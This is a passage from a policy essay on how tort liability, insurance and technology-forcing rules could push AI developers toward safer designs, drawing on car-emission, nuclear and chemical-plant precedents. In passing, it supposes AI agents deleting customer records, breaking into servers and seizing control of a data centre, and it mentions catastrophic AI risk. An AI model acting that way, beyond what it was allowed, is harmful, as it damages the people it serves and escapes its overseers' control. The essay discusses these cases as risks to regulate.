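| Negligence | 1 | 10 | Costs the company 9 |
| Strict liability | 21 | 14 | Saves the company 7 |

Under negligence, a company that already sells a learned system has reason to avoid funding the search for a safer design and to hope that nobody else finds one. A newcomer with no such product has reason to search, because a safer design would raise its rivals' legal duties and the newcomer could sell them the design. But few newcomers can afford to develop a general-purpose assistant.

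Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for the most advanced AI. US law already applies strict liability to activities that remain unusually dangerous even when people are careful. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries they cause, whatever precautions they took. He identifies the need to prove negligence as one of two main failings of current US law in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Negligence is especially hard to prove when a claimant has to show what a developer should have done differently in training a network that nobody fully understands.

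### Finding a reasonable alternative design

The main American test for a defective design comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published it in 1998, and it has legal force only where courts adopt it. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe.

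Suppose a coding agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes a small firm's customer records. The firm could argue that the agent should have asked for approval before any irreversible deletion. This would be easy to prove, because companies already sell agents with such a check. The firm could also argue that the developer should have built a preference-uncertain agent, which would have accounted for the possibility that it had misunderstood. An expert would then have to testify that such an agent could have done the same work. The best evidence so far is an assistant that built a quarter of a Minecraft house, so this argument would fail.

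The alternative does not have to be on sale. Under the official comments, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, an alternative qualifies if experts believe the maker could reasonably have adopted it at the time of sale. A convincing university prototype could therefore expose a whole industry to lawsuits before any company sold the new design, probably first for narrow tasks. This possibility gives governments another reason to fund the research Russell wants, since the research could have a legal effect without leading to a commercial product.

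Even then, most claimants would choose a retrofit as their alternative design. They only have to prove one alternative, and a small change to the existing product is easier to defend than a new architecture. They would need the new architecture only when no available retrofit would have prevented their injury.

The standard of proof slightly favours larger safety improvements. A claimant usually has to show that the alternative design would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A redesign that cuts the risk of an accident from 10 to 2 per cent would have prevented about 80 per cent of accidents. A filter that cuts the risk only to 6 per cent would have prevented 40 per cent, so a claimant who proposed it would need evidence about the particular accident as well as statistics.

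A bigger difficulty arises when a product is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safer. In *Design Defects Under the Proposed Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third)*, Dreier assessed a draft of the test from a judge's point of view and found it workable, but he saw a possible gap for egregiously unsafe products and for nearly useless products that should not be on the market but have no safer design. FindLaw reports that the Institute's comments do allow liability without an alternative design if a product is so dangerous and so useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it.

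This exception is unlikely to cover a popular AI assistant, because people find it useful. Russell would keep a product off the market until its maker knows how to make it safe. But under section 2(b), a maker can more easily defend a useful product if no one knows how to make it safer.

### Can a whole industry be negligent?

A company might argue that it did what every other AI company does. American courts have rejected this as a complete defence since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court decision by Hand. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered after hearing one. The two tugs had missed the forecasts because their masters' private radios were not working.

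Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The court held the tugs liable because working radios would have given their captains enough warning to take shelter.

The facts of the case are narrower than this principle. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and some tugs already had them. Hand noted that the court did not have to condemn a practice that everyone followed, because the owners of those tugs had already shown that a radio was worthwhile. Owners could also retrofit a radio without changing the tug.

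The closest AI equivalent is a safeguard that one company uses and others do not. If one coding agent has an automated check that stops most dangerous commands, a company that sells an agent without one is in a similar position to the tug owners. A court would have to go much further to find the whole industry negligent for building learned systems at all, because it would have to decide that companies should have adopted a design that none of them had shown could do the job.

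### What claimants have argued so far

The best-known American case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and strict product liability, arguing under both claims that ChatGPT's design was defective. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they said OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

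This alternative is a strong choice because OpenAI cannot easily claim that its own technology was impractical. But it is a retrofit, so a win for the parents would encourage companies to add better safeguards for vulnerable users, which could save lives, without encouraging them to change the architecture.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it. Causation is often hard to prove when a product harms someone through conversation, because the person's own history and choices also contribute.

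California's law favors claimants more than section 2(b) does. A design can be found defective there because the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Even if the product meets that test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that cannot explain how its system works may find this hard to prove, so shifting the burden of proof to developers could encourage redesign more than raising damages would.

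Courts have let several cases go forward. In Florida, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a case alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself.

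These rulings make lawsuits a more serious financial threat, but they allow claims to proceed without deciding whether a design is defective. A settlement also sets no precedent about which alternative design a company should have chosen.

### A federal bill

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI throughout the United States. The bill had not advanced beyond introduction by the end of August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*.

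The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, along with the choice of training data and fine-tuning. This would stop a developer from arguing that it never designed a behaviour that emerged during training. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue for harms including injury, financial loss and damage to reputation.

A claimant alleging negligent design would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, a requirement worded almost the same as section 2(b). The bill makes an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design but does not define the phrase. It separately imposes strict liability for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, even if the developer took all possible care. The text ties the alternative-design requirement to the negligence claim, so it is unclear whether a strict liability claim would also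 require proof of an alternative.

That ambiguity could matter a great deal to a company with a safer design. If strict liability claims require a safer alternative design, the maker of a learned system faces little pressure from them until someone builds one. If they do not, the maker may have to pay for harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent, which gives it a reason to find out how. Legislators who want to encourage new designs should settle this point in the text of the law.

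The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of an online session from January, Russell complained that Microsoft's licence caps the company's liability at $5. Liability rules cannot affect a company's choice of design if customers routinely sign away their claims and outsiders cannot sue.

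### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its preamble states that developers of software, including AI systems, should count as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024). The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

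Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove negligence or describe a better design. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This helps people injured by a system that its maker cannot explain.

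A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A company cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the defence depends on what science as a whole could have discovered. Member states can choose to remove this defence.

How well this defence works for AI depends on what a court counts as the defect. If the defect is a learned system's dangerous response to one strange prompt, the developer has a plausible defence, because nobody could have found every such prompt. But the whole industry knows that these prompts exist, so if the defect is the system's general unpredictability, the developer knew about it before the product went on sale.

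The first interpretation would reward opacity, because the maker of an unreadable network might claim that its defect was impossible to discover. The maker of a preference-uncertain agent could not easily say the same of a mistaken assumption, since the agent's assumptions are explicit. Courts can avoid this perverse result by treating known unpredictability as itself a defect.

The directive also compensates only individuals. A company whose servers an AI agent broke into, as happened several times in 2026, would have to sue under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault and causation easier to prove in such claims, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

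### Harm that nobody can pay for

A company can lose no more than it owns. If the company in the example is worth $60 billion, a harm of $200 billion or $200 trillion costs it the same $60 billion. The redesign can save the company at most 0.08 × 60 = $4.8 billion in expected damages, which is less than the extra $9 billion the redesign costs, so the company chooses the retrofit however terrible the harm would be.

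In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its maker. The company has no financial reason to care how much worse than that the disaster could get. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible.

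His remedy is to charge companies for these disasters in advance by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases. Suppose an agent has a one in 5,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $20 billion a year. It also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a smaller incident of the same kind, such as briefly seizing control of a data centre. If courts award $200 billion in punitive damages for each smaller incident, the company expects to pay 0.1 × 200 = $20 billion a year, which matches the expected loss from the catastrophe.

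But the company may be able to prevent the incidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose that a filter costing $1 billion a year and a redesign costing $10 billion a year would each prevent 90 per cent of the incidents. Either would save the company $18 billion in expected punitive damages, so it would buy the filter. If the filter reduced the risk of catastrophe by only 5 per cent and the redesign reduced it by 90 per cent, the company's choice would prevent $1 billion in expected losses instead of $18 billion.

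Weil concedes that companies might eliminate such warning shots without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to further reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. In this example, an incident that the filter could have stopped would lead to little in punitive damages, because the filter barely reduces the risk of catastrophe. Once the company had the filter, only the redesign could stop most of the remaining incidents, so those would justify large awards.

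This would give companies a financial incentive to choose the right design, but the awards would have to be enormous. With the filter in place, the expected catastrophic loss is still $19 billion a year, while the chance of an incident is only 1 per cent, so each award would have to be $1.9 trillion to make the company bear the whole expected loss. Few companies could pay that, so the original problem returns. Weil's approach works best when small incidents are common and closely related to the disaster.

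The second failing he identifies in current US law is its strict limits on punitive damages. The Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. An incident that did $1 billion of damage might therefore justify about $9 billion in punitive damages, far below the $200 billion in the example. A legislature might have more freedom than a jury, but a court would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened and how much a particular design would reduce it.

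Weil maintains that most critics of his proposals doubt the catastrophic risk or the political feasibility, rather than the merits. But Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who accept that AI is risky, argue that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments introduce regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the core problem directly. This is a strong reply for harms that a company can pay for. For the worst harms, however, the award depends on the same kind of risk estimate that a regulator would need before release, and the court makes that estimate only after the product has hurt someone.

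### Insurance

Stellar Moments reports that in the January session Russell described a chain of incentives in which liability makes companies buy insurance, insurers demand safety processes, and companies then build safer products. His main example is domestic electricity, which at first caused frequent fires and electrocutions. Insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, and Russell thinks that without it people would have adopted electricity much more slowly.

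Liability insurance could reward safer AI products if they get cheaper cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares AI insurance to car insurance, which can offer careful drivers discounts, and suggests linking AI premiums to safety standards and certification. It adds that requiring insurance would guarantee victims some compensation. The requirement could also make a company with few assets pay for risks it would otherwise ignore.

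But insurers can reward only the safety they can measure. Suppose 1,000 customers use a new preference-uncertain agent for a year without making a claim. By the 3/n rule, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the annual claim rate is below about three in 1,000. If a learned system has produced 1,000 claims from a million customers, the insurer knows that its rate is about one in 1,000. A cautious insurer could reasonably charge more for the new agent, even if it is much safer. A certificate based on the reasons for an agent's safety as well as its record would help correct this.

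Insurers in 2025 and 2026 often did not price AI risk. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report finding that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI risk was in policies that neither mention nor exclude it, which the industry calls "silent AI". In the same article, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. A premium that doesn't depend on which AI system a customer uses gives nobody a reason to choose a safer one.

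Some insurers began to withdraw instead. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many US policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the retreat was unintentionally slowing the use of AI. An exclusion makes a business customer think about the risk, and the customer might look for a safer supplier. But it also removes the insurer, who was supposed to inspect the product and demand improvements.

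CSIS, a research institute in Washington, wants governments to license independent bodies to verify AI products against auditable standards. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that limits the nuclear industry's liability. Verification would help insurers recognise a safer design. The backstop could make insurance available again, but it would weaken the incentive to redesign unless companies with riskier systems paid more for the protection.

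Weil would require companies to buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). If no insurer would cover a model, the requirement would effectively ban it. That might be sensible for a model whose risks nobody can estimate, but it could also block a new design that insurers refuse to cover only because it has no track record.

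Russell's other example, the Boeing 737 Max, is better evidence for approval before release than for liability. Stellar Moments reports that he blames weak certification for two crashes that killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. Boeing knew it could be sued over a crash, but that did not prevent either accident.

### Rewarding architecture directly

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes tying liability more directly to a system's design. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and very high intelligence. Their makers would face strict liability, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

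A company could escape strict liability by making a safety case that its system lacks one of the three properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable system that only answers questions is not autonomous. The makers of such systems would get a "safe harbour" and pay only if they were at fault. A company could also qualify by showing that its system was small enough or had strong enough guarantees that people could control it. Courts could order a company to stop a clearly dangerous project before anyone was hurt.

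The safe harbour itself would do little for a redesign that rarely causes harm, because its expected liability is already low. In the running example, suppose the retrofitted system faces strict liability, while the redesign qualifies for the safe harbour and courts find its maker at fault in a quarter of accidents. The redesign then costs 10 + 0.005S, where S is the size of the harm, and the retrofit costs 1 + 0.1S. The threshold for redesign falls from $112.5 billion to about $95 billion.

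A company could qualify more cheaply by restricting its learned system. Suppose it limits the system to narrow tasks at a total cost of $4 billion, including lost sales, and the chance of harm falls to 3 per cent. If the courts act as before, its expected cost is 4 + 0.0075S billion dollars. This is cheaper than the ordinary retrofit once the harm exceeds about $32 billion, and it stays cheaper than the redesign until the harm exceeds $2.4 trillion. Aguirre would probably welcome this result, because he wants companies to build narrower and more passive tools. It would also help Russell's formal oracles, since they do not act on the world themselves. It would do little for preference-uncertain agents that aim to replace general assistants.

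To qualify, those agents would need guarantees of control. Aguirre wants a guarantee to include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The off-switch theorem could be part of that reason, but a learned system inside a verified gate might meet the same condition with less work.

The boundaries between the categories would also be hard to enforce. Aguirre acknowledges that greatly improving a system in one respect tends to improve it in the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. A customer could connect a question-answering model to a program that carries out its answers and then prompts it for the next step. The original developer would have little reason to prevent this unless it lost its safe harbour whenever a customer made such a change, in which case it would need a design that stayed passive even when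 customers tried to make it act.

Aguirre thinks governments could clarify liability quickly while they set up a regulator. But he considers liability ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and would eventually replace it with licences that depend on safety cases. For now, most laws on advanced AI expose companies to much smaller losses than those in these examples. California's 2025 law on frontier AI caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law does not focus on making companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

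## What happened when other industries were made to build safer designs?

The US limits on car exhaust are the closest precedent for Russell's plan. In 1970, Congress set limits that no car on sale could meet and let carmakers decide how to comply. Most chose a retrofit, while Honda chose a redesign, which it later gave up. Reactor builders and chemical companies have faced different kinds of rules, which have rarely forced a redesign.

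### A limit that no car could meet

Technology forcing means setting a standard that no existing product meets, so that industry has to invent one that does. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds the condition that someone must already have shown, in an experiment or a pilot project, that the standard is feasible.

Regulators in California had first waited for workable pollution controls to exist before requiring them. In the 1950s, a county lawyer in Los Angeles advised that the county could not require pollution controls on cars until a satisfactory device was on the market. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) reports that a later state law required exhaust controls two years after California had certified two workable devices. Carmakers therefore had little reason to produce a workable device, just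 as a company facing only negligence claims has little reason to look for a safer design.

Independent companies developed four devices instead. The Air & Waste Management Association (2009) reports that the carmakers used none of them and quickly introduced their own controls, and that many of the independent developers then left the field. The same could happen to a newcomer that invents a safer AI design. Its invention might raise its rivals' legal duties, as described earlier, without persuading any of them to buy it.

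Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments, wanted limits based on public health even if industry had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The law required 90 per cent cuts in emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the limits as 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

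The carmakers fought these dates and won several delays. In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed the 1975 limits by a year and set weaker interim ones. In 1977, Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile, two and a half times the original. New cars did not meet the original standards nationwide until 1994, according to *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006).

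Even so, American carmakers adopted catalytic converters quickly. No new car had one in the 1974 model year, and more than 80 per cent had one in 1975. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that pollution per mile from new vehicles has fallen by over 99 per cent since US standards began in 1967. A retrofit can therefore achieve almost everything a legislature wants, if regulators can measure the harm and keep tightening the limit.

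### The converter and the engine

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust pipe, where small amounts of metals such as platinum help hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The engine still produces the pollution, so the first converters were retrofits in the same sense as a filter on a chatbot. Leaded petrol ruined the catalyst, so oil companies also had to supply unleaded fuel.

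Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove, because the converter has to take oxygen away from them while adding oxygen to the other two pollutants. A three-way converter can do both only if the engine burns close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight. Carmakers therefore put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer in the car to keep adjusting the fuel. By 1981, 69 per cent of new American cars had a three-way converter, fuel injection or both.

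The add-on had forced carmakers to redesign how they fed the engine. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* similarly describes carmakers rethinking combustion as well as capturing exhaust. AI retrofits could also lead developers to change the underlying design. A monitor might work well only if developers train an agent to record its plans in a form the monitor can read. That training would change the agent, but it would not make it uncertain about what people want.

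Honda started with the engine. Each cylinder of its CVCC (Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion) engine had a small extra chamber around the spark plug. About 5 per cent of the air and fuel entered this chamber as a rich mixture of roughly four parts air to one part fuel, which ignites easily. The other 95 per cent entered the main cylinder at about 20 to 1, which is normally too lean to burn steadily. The spark lit the rich mixture, and the flame spread into the lean mixture and burned it slowly.

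If those percentages are by weight, the whole charge contained about 17 parts of air to one of fuel. The extra air and slow burn helped hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide burn up, while the lower peak temperature produced less nitrogen oxide. In December 1972, the CVCC became the first engine to pass the EPA's test for the 1975 limits, and it needed no converter.

The National Academy of Sciences (1973) told Congress that this engine promised to be cheaper and more durable than catalysts. The Academy's cost estimates include fuel, maintenance and the purchase price of the controls spread over five years.

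| Emission controls | Extra cost per car per year, compared with a 1970 engine |
|---|---|
| 1973 engine | $100 |
| Single catalyst, for the 1975 limits | $225 |
| Dual catalyst, for the 1976 limits | $270 |
| Honda's type of engine | $70 |

People bought about 10 million new cars a year, so choosing Honda's type of engine over the dual catalyst would have saved each year's buyers $2 billion annually. But the Academy feared that a "relatively ponderous" industry, once committed to catalysts, would keep making them for years. It wanted the government to get the best result without dictating the technology, but admitted it had no recommendation for how to do so.

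Sources disagree about how good Honda's CVCC engine was. Detroit's engineers complained that it was short of power, used too much fuel and would not work in large V-8s. Abernathy and Ronan conclude that tests by the EPA, Honda and others proved them wrong, and note that CVCC cars had the best estimated mileage of the 300 cars the EPA tested from 1974 to 1977. Zhu and colleagues think the engine had serious drawbacks in power and fuel economy, and that it barely passed the 1975 test after delicate adjustments to a small engine. The mileage ranking does not settle the disagreement, because a small, light car uses little fuel with almost any engine.

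Zhu and colleagues have the stronger case on nitrogen oxides. Honda's redesigned engine met one year's limit, but it could not cut these emissions by the 90 per cent needed to meet the stricter limit that followed. The company first added a device that treated the exhaust and eventually switched to catalytic converters.

### Why Honda, and why not Detroit?

Honda began this work in 1968, two years before the Clean Air Act, so the Act did not prompt it. California, Honda's best export market, was already tightening its rules, and Honda needed something new to compete with larger Japanese carmakers. In 1969 it sold less than a third as many cars in Japan as Toyota did, yet in 1970 it spent about $25 million on cleaner engines, slightly more than Toyota or Nissan spent on pollution research. Its motorcycle business helped keep it independent of foreign partners.

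Honda didn't invent the principle either. A British engineer, Harry Ricardo, had worked on engines with rich and lean layers of fuel in the 1920s, and Soviet engineers later built one with a separate small chamber much like Honda's. Texaco and Ford had experimental versions. Honda rejected gas turbines, steam engines and electric cars, partly because it thought most alternative engines were at least ten years from mass production. It wanted a design that existing factories could build and other carmakers could license, so the most successful redesign of the period was fairly conservative.

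The large American companies had much less time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that when the Act passed, carmakers had less than three years to develop new controls, after allowing for the time needed to prepare factories. If a new type of engine takes ten years to develop, a company that has not already started cannot use one to meet a three-year deadline.

The number of engines a company makes also affects whether a redesign or a converter is cheaper. Suppose redesigning each engine costs $100 million, while developing a converter that fits every engine costs $500 million. A company with three engines would spend $300 million on redesigns, which is $200 million less than the converter. A company with 20 engines would spend $2 billion on redesigns, so it would choose the converter. Zhu and colleagues explain Honda's choice the same way, saying it had only a few small models to change.

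This supports the argument that short deadlines favour add-ons, but it does not prove that a longer deadline would have favoured Honda's engine. Zhu and colleagues think catalysts would probably have won anyway, because most carmakers already thought they were the best option. Japan, which set a later but much firmer deadline than the United States, also ended up with catalysts.

### A deadline that held

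Japan adopted limits equivalent to the American ones in 1972, and its carmakers also called them impossible to meet. At a government hearing in June 1974, Honda broke with the others and proposed an interim limit on nitrogen oxides that its own engine could meet, because a long delay would have denied it the chance to show off that engine.

Seven large cities with left-wing governments then held their own hearing. They cited Honda's engine as evidence that the strict limits were feasible, and newspapers attacked Toyota and Nissan for doing less than a smaller rival. In December, a new prime minister, Takeo Miki, took office on a promise of clean government and ordered officials to reconsider a report that had hinted at further delays. Within weeks, the government set an interim limit of 0.6 grams per kilometre for 1976 and a final limit of 0.25 for 1978.

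In June 1977, Toyota began selling a car with a three-way converter that met the final limit, and Nissan followed a month later. Less than a year earlier, the president of General Motors had told an interviewer that officials could "close the plants, put someone in jail, maybe me", but the company would still build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards.

Zhu and colleagues point out that almost everyone had misjudged the technology. The large carmakers were wrong that nobody could meet the limit in time, and the cities were wrong to treat Honda's engine as proof that someone could. Toyota had been working on catalysts since the late 1960s and needed recent advances in oxygen sensors and fuel injection, so the deadline sped up an invention already under way.

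This suggests that preference-uncertain agents could be useful in a way Russell may not want. A convincing prototype could persuade a government to hold to a strict red line, and the makers of learned systems might then find a way to retrofit their systems to meet it. The public would be safer, but the prototype's design would disappear from the market, as Honda's engine did.

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, also emphasise how governments carry out a mandate. They compare the Clean Air Act with a 1969 American rule on airbags. Catalysts were on most new cars within five years, while airbags became compulsory in all new passenger cars only in the 1998 model year, nearly three decades after the rule. In Lee and colleagues' summary of the argument, the EPA was more credible because long delays required an Act of Congress, whereas the road safety agency could postpone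 its own rule. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the two technologies as equally ready. A supplier and a carmaker have to develop an airbag system together, and its complexity may also explain part of the delay.

### Reactors and the rules written for them

So much experience and investment can also go into one technology that regulators write their rules to fit it. Nearly all American nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that engineers considered this design inferior to others and that it won largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy had paid for much of that development because it wanted reactors for submarines.

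The main safety problem with a nuclear reactor is that it keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the products of the chain reaction go on decaying. Just after shutdown, this is about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output, or about 200 megawatts for a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. The core can melt if nothing removes the heat. Older light-water plants depend on pumps, backup power and emergency cooling to remove it. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the power supplies, and three cores melted.

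Engineers can reduce this dependence in two ways. A reactor with passive safety uses gravity or natural circulation to move the cooling water, so cooling continues for a time without pumps. A reactor with inherent safety removes the danger through its basic physics. Some small gas-cooled reactors, for example, have heat-resistant fuel and lose heat through their walls fast enough that the fuel stays intact even without coolant.

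The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the existing plants under rules called Parts 50 and 52. These were largely tailored to large light-water reactors, and many newer designs don't fit them, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). For example, some requirements concern the metal tubes that hold solid fuel, but some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in a liquid and have no such tubes. The developer has to get exemptions from rules that make no sense for its reactor and then persuade the NRC to accept something else in their place, an expense that its light-water competitor doesn't have.

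*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that reliance on light water has kept engineers from developing safer reactors, even after severe accidents. The licensing rules alone probably don't explain this. The NRC approved the AP1000, a light-water reactor with passive cooling, under the old rules, and in 2023 it permitted construction of a small test reactor cooled by molten salt. Unfamiliar designs also lack suppliers, trained operators and a record of what they cost to build.

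In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC affirmed the resulting rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), with an effective date of 29 April (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026). Part 53 sets safety goals and lets developers use risk analysis to work out what their design needs to meet them. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that molten-salt and gas-cooled designs should no longer need numerous exemptions, and that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by up to half.

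These are forecasts for a very new rule. Part 53 is also optional. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older pathways remain open, so a company with a familiar light-water design can keep using them. Part 53 reduces the penalty on newer designs without forcing anyone to choose a newer design. It may not remove the whole penalty, because a risk analysis needs data on how often parts fail, and a new type of reactor has little operating history.

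The nuclear case is a warning about timing more than a model for forcing redesign. The regulator took about half a century to write a general alternative to rules based on the first successful technology, including seven years after Congress ordered the change.

### Removing the hazard from a chemical plant

A rule's effect on design depends on whether it limits what comes out of a process or what goes into it. US limits on sulphur pollution led coal-fired power stations to improve scrubbers, which clean the gas after combustion. Lee and colleagues recount that restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in many aerosol cans, led manufacturers to develop other propellants and new pumps that were cheaper than the old ones. Manufacturers could not have complied with a ban on the gas by adding a device to the can.

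Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer at ICI, made a similar distinction within chemical plants. In 1974, a leak of hot cyclohexane had exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Kletz's principle was "What you don't have, can't leak". He wanted engineers to ask whether a plant needed so much dangerous material before they turned to stronger pipes, gas detectors and sprinklers.

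His approach, inherently safer design, has four main methods. A plant can keep less of a hazardous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process so there are fewer ways to make a mistake. For example, a water treatment plant can replace its tanks of chlorine gas with bleach. This removes the risk of gas leaking from a tank, whereas a chlorine detector only warns people after a leak has begun.

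In 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant stored tens of tonnes of this toxic chemical to make its product, although its operators could have made the chemical in small amounts as they used it. The refrigeration that should have kept the chemical cool was off, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. Poor maintenance had weakened several safeguards at the same time, so a disaster was more likely than it seemed on paper.

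Some regulators have required companies to consider inherently safer designs. Contra Costa County in California, which has several oil refineries, adopted such an ordinance in 1998. It requires companies to choose inherently safer systems to the greatest extent feasible and to document their reasons if they decide that one is not feasible. In 2005, New Jersey ordered chemical plants to review inherently safer options, and in 2008 it extended the requirement to other hazardous plants, but it let the companies decide what to adopt.

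A duty to consider an alternative changes a plant mainly when the company has overlooked a good option. Suppose a substitute chemical would cost $4 million to introduce and save $6 million in insurance, maintenance and safety equipment. Managers who reviewed it would probably switch. If it would save only $2 million, they could complete the same review, record that the change is too expensive and keep the old process. The number of completed reviews is therefore a poor measure of how many plants have removed a hazard.

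Even a company that knows about a safer option may not adopt it. In August 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The fire sent smoke over the area, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron's own specialists had warned about this kind of corrosion for years, and that steel containing more chromium would have resisted it. Using that steel is a modest redesign, and any refinery can buy it. A city ordinance modelled on the county's required Chevron to review safer alternatives, but this had not led the company to install the better steel there.

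Blue Plains, a large wastewater plant in Washington, replaced its chlorine gas with a bleach solution within months of the September 2001 attacks, although no rule required the change. Its managers feared that terrorists could release the gas over the city, and they could switch easily because a tested substitute was available.

Federal policy has changed so often that it has made sense for companies to wait before spending money on safer designs. In January 2017, the EPA required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to analyse safer alternatives, but it withdrew the requirement in 2019. In March 2024, it issued a stronger rule that also required some refineries and chemical plants, such as those close to another such plant and those that had recently had an accident, to put in at least one practicable safeguard. Companies had until 2027 to comply with the main new duties, but in March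 2025, under a new president, the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule.

### Certification and the 737 MAX

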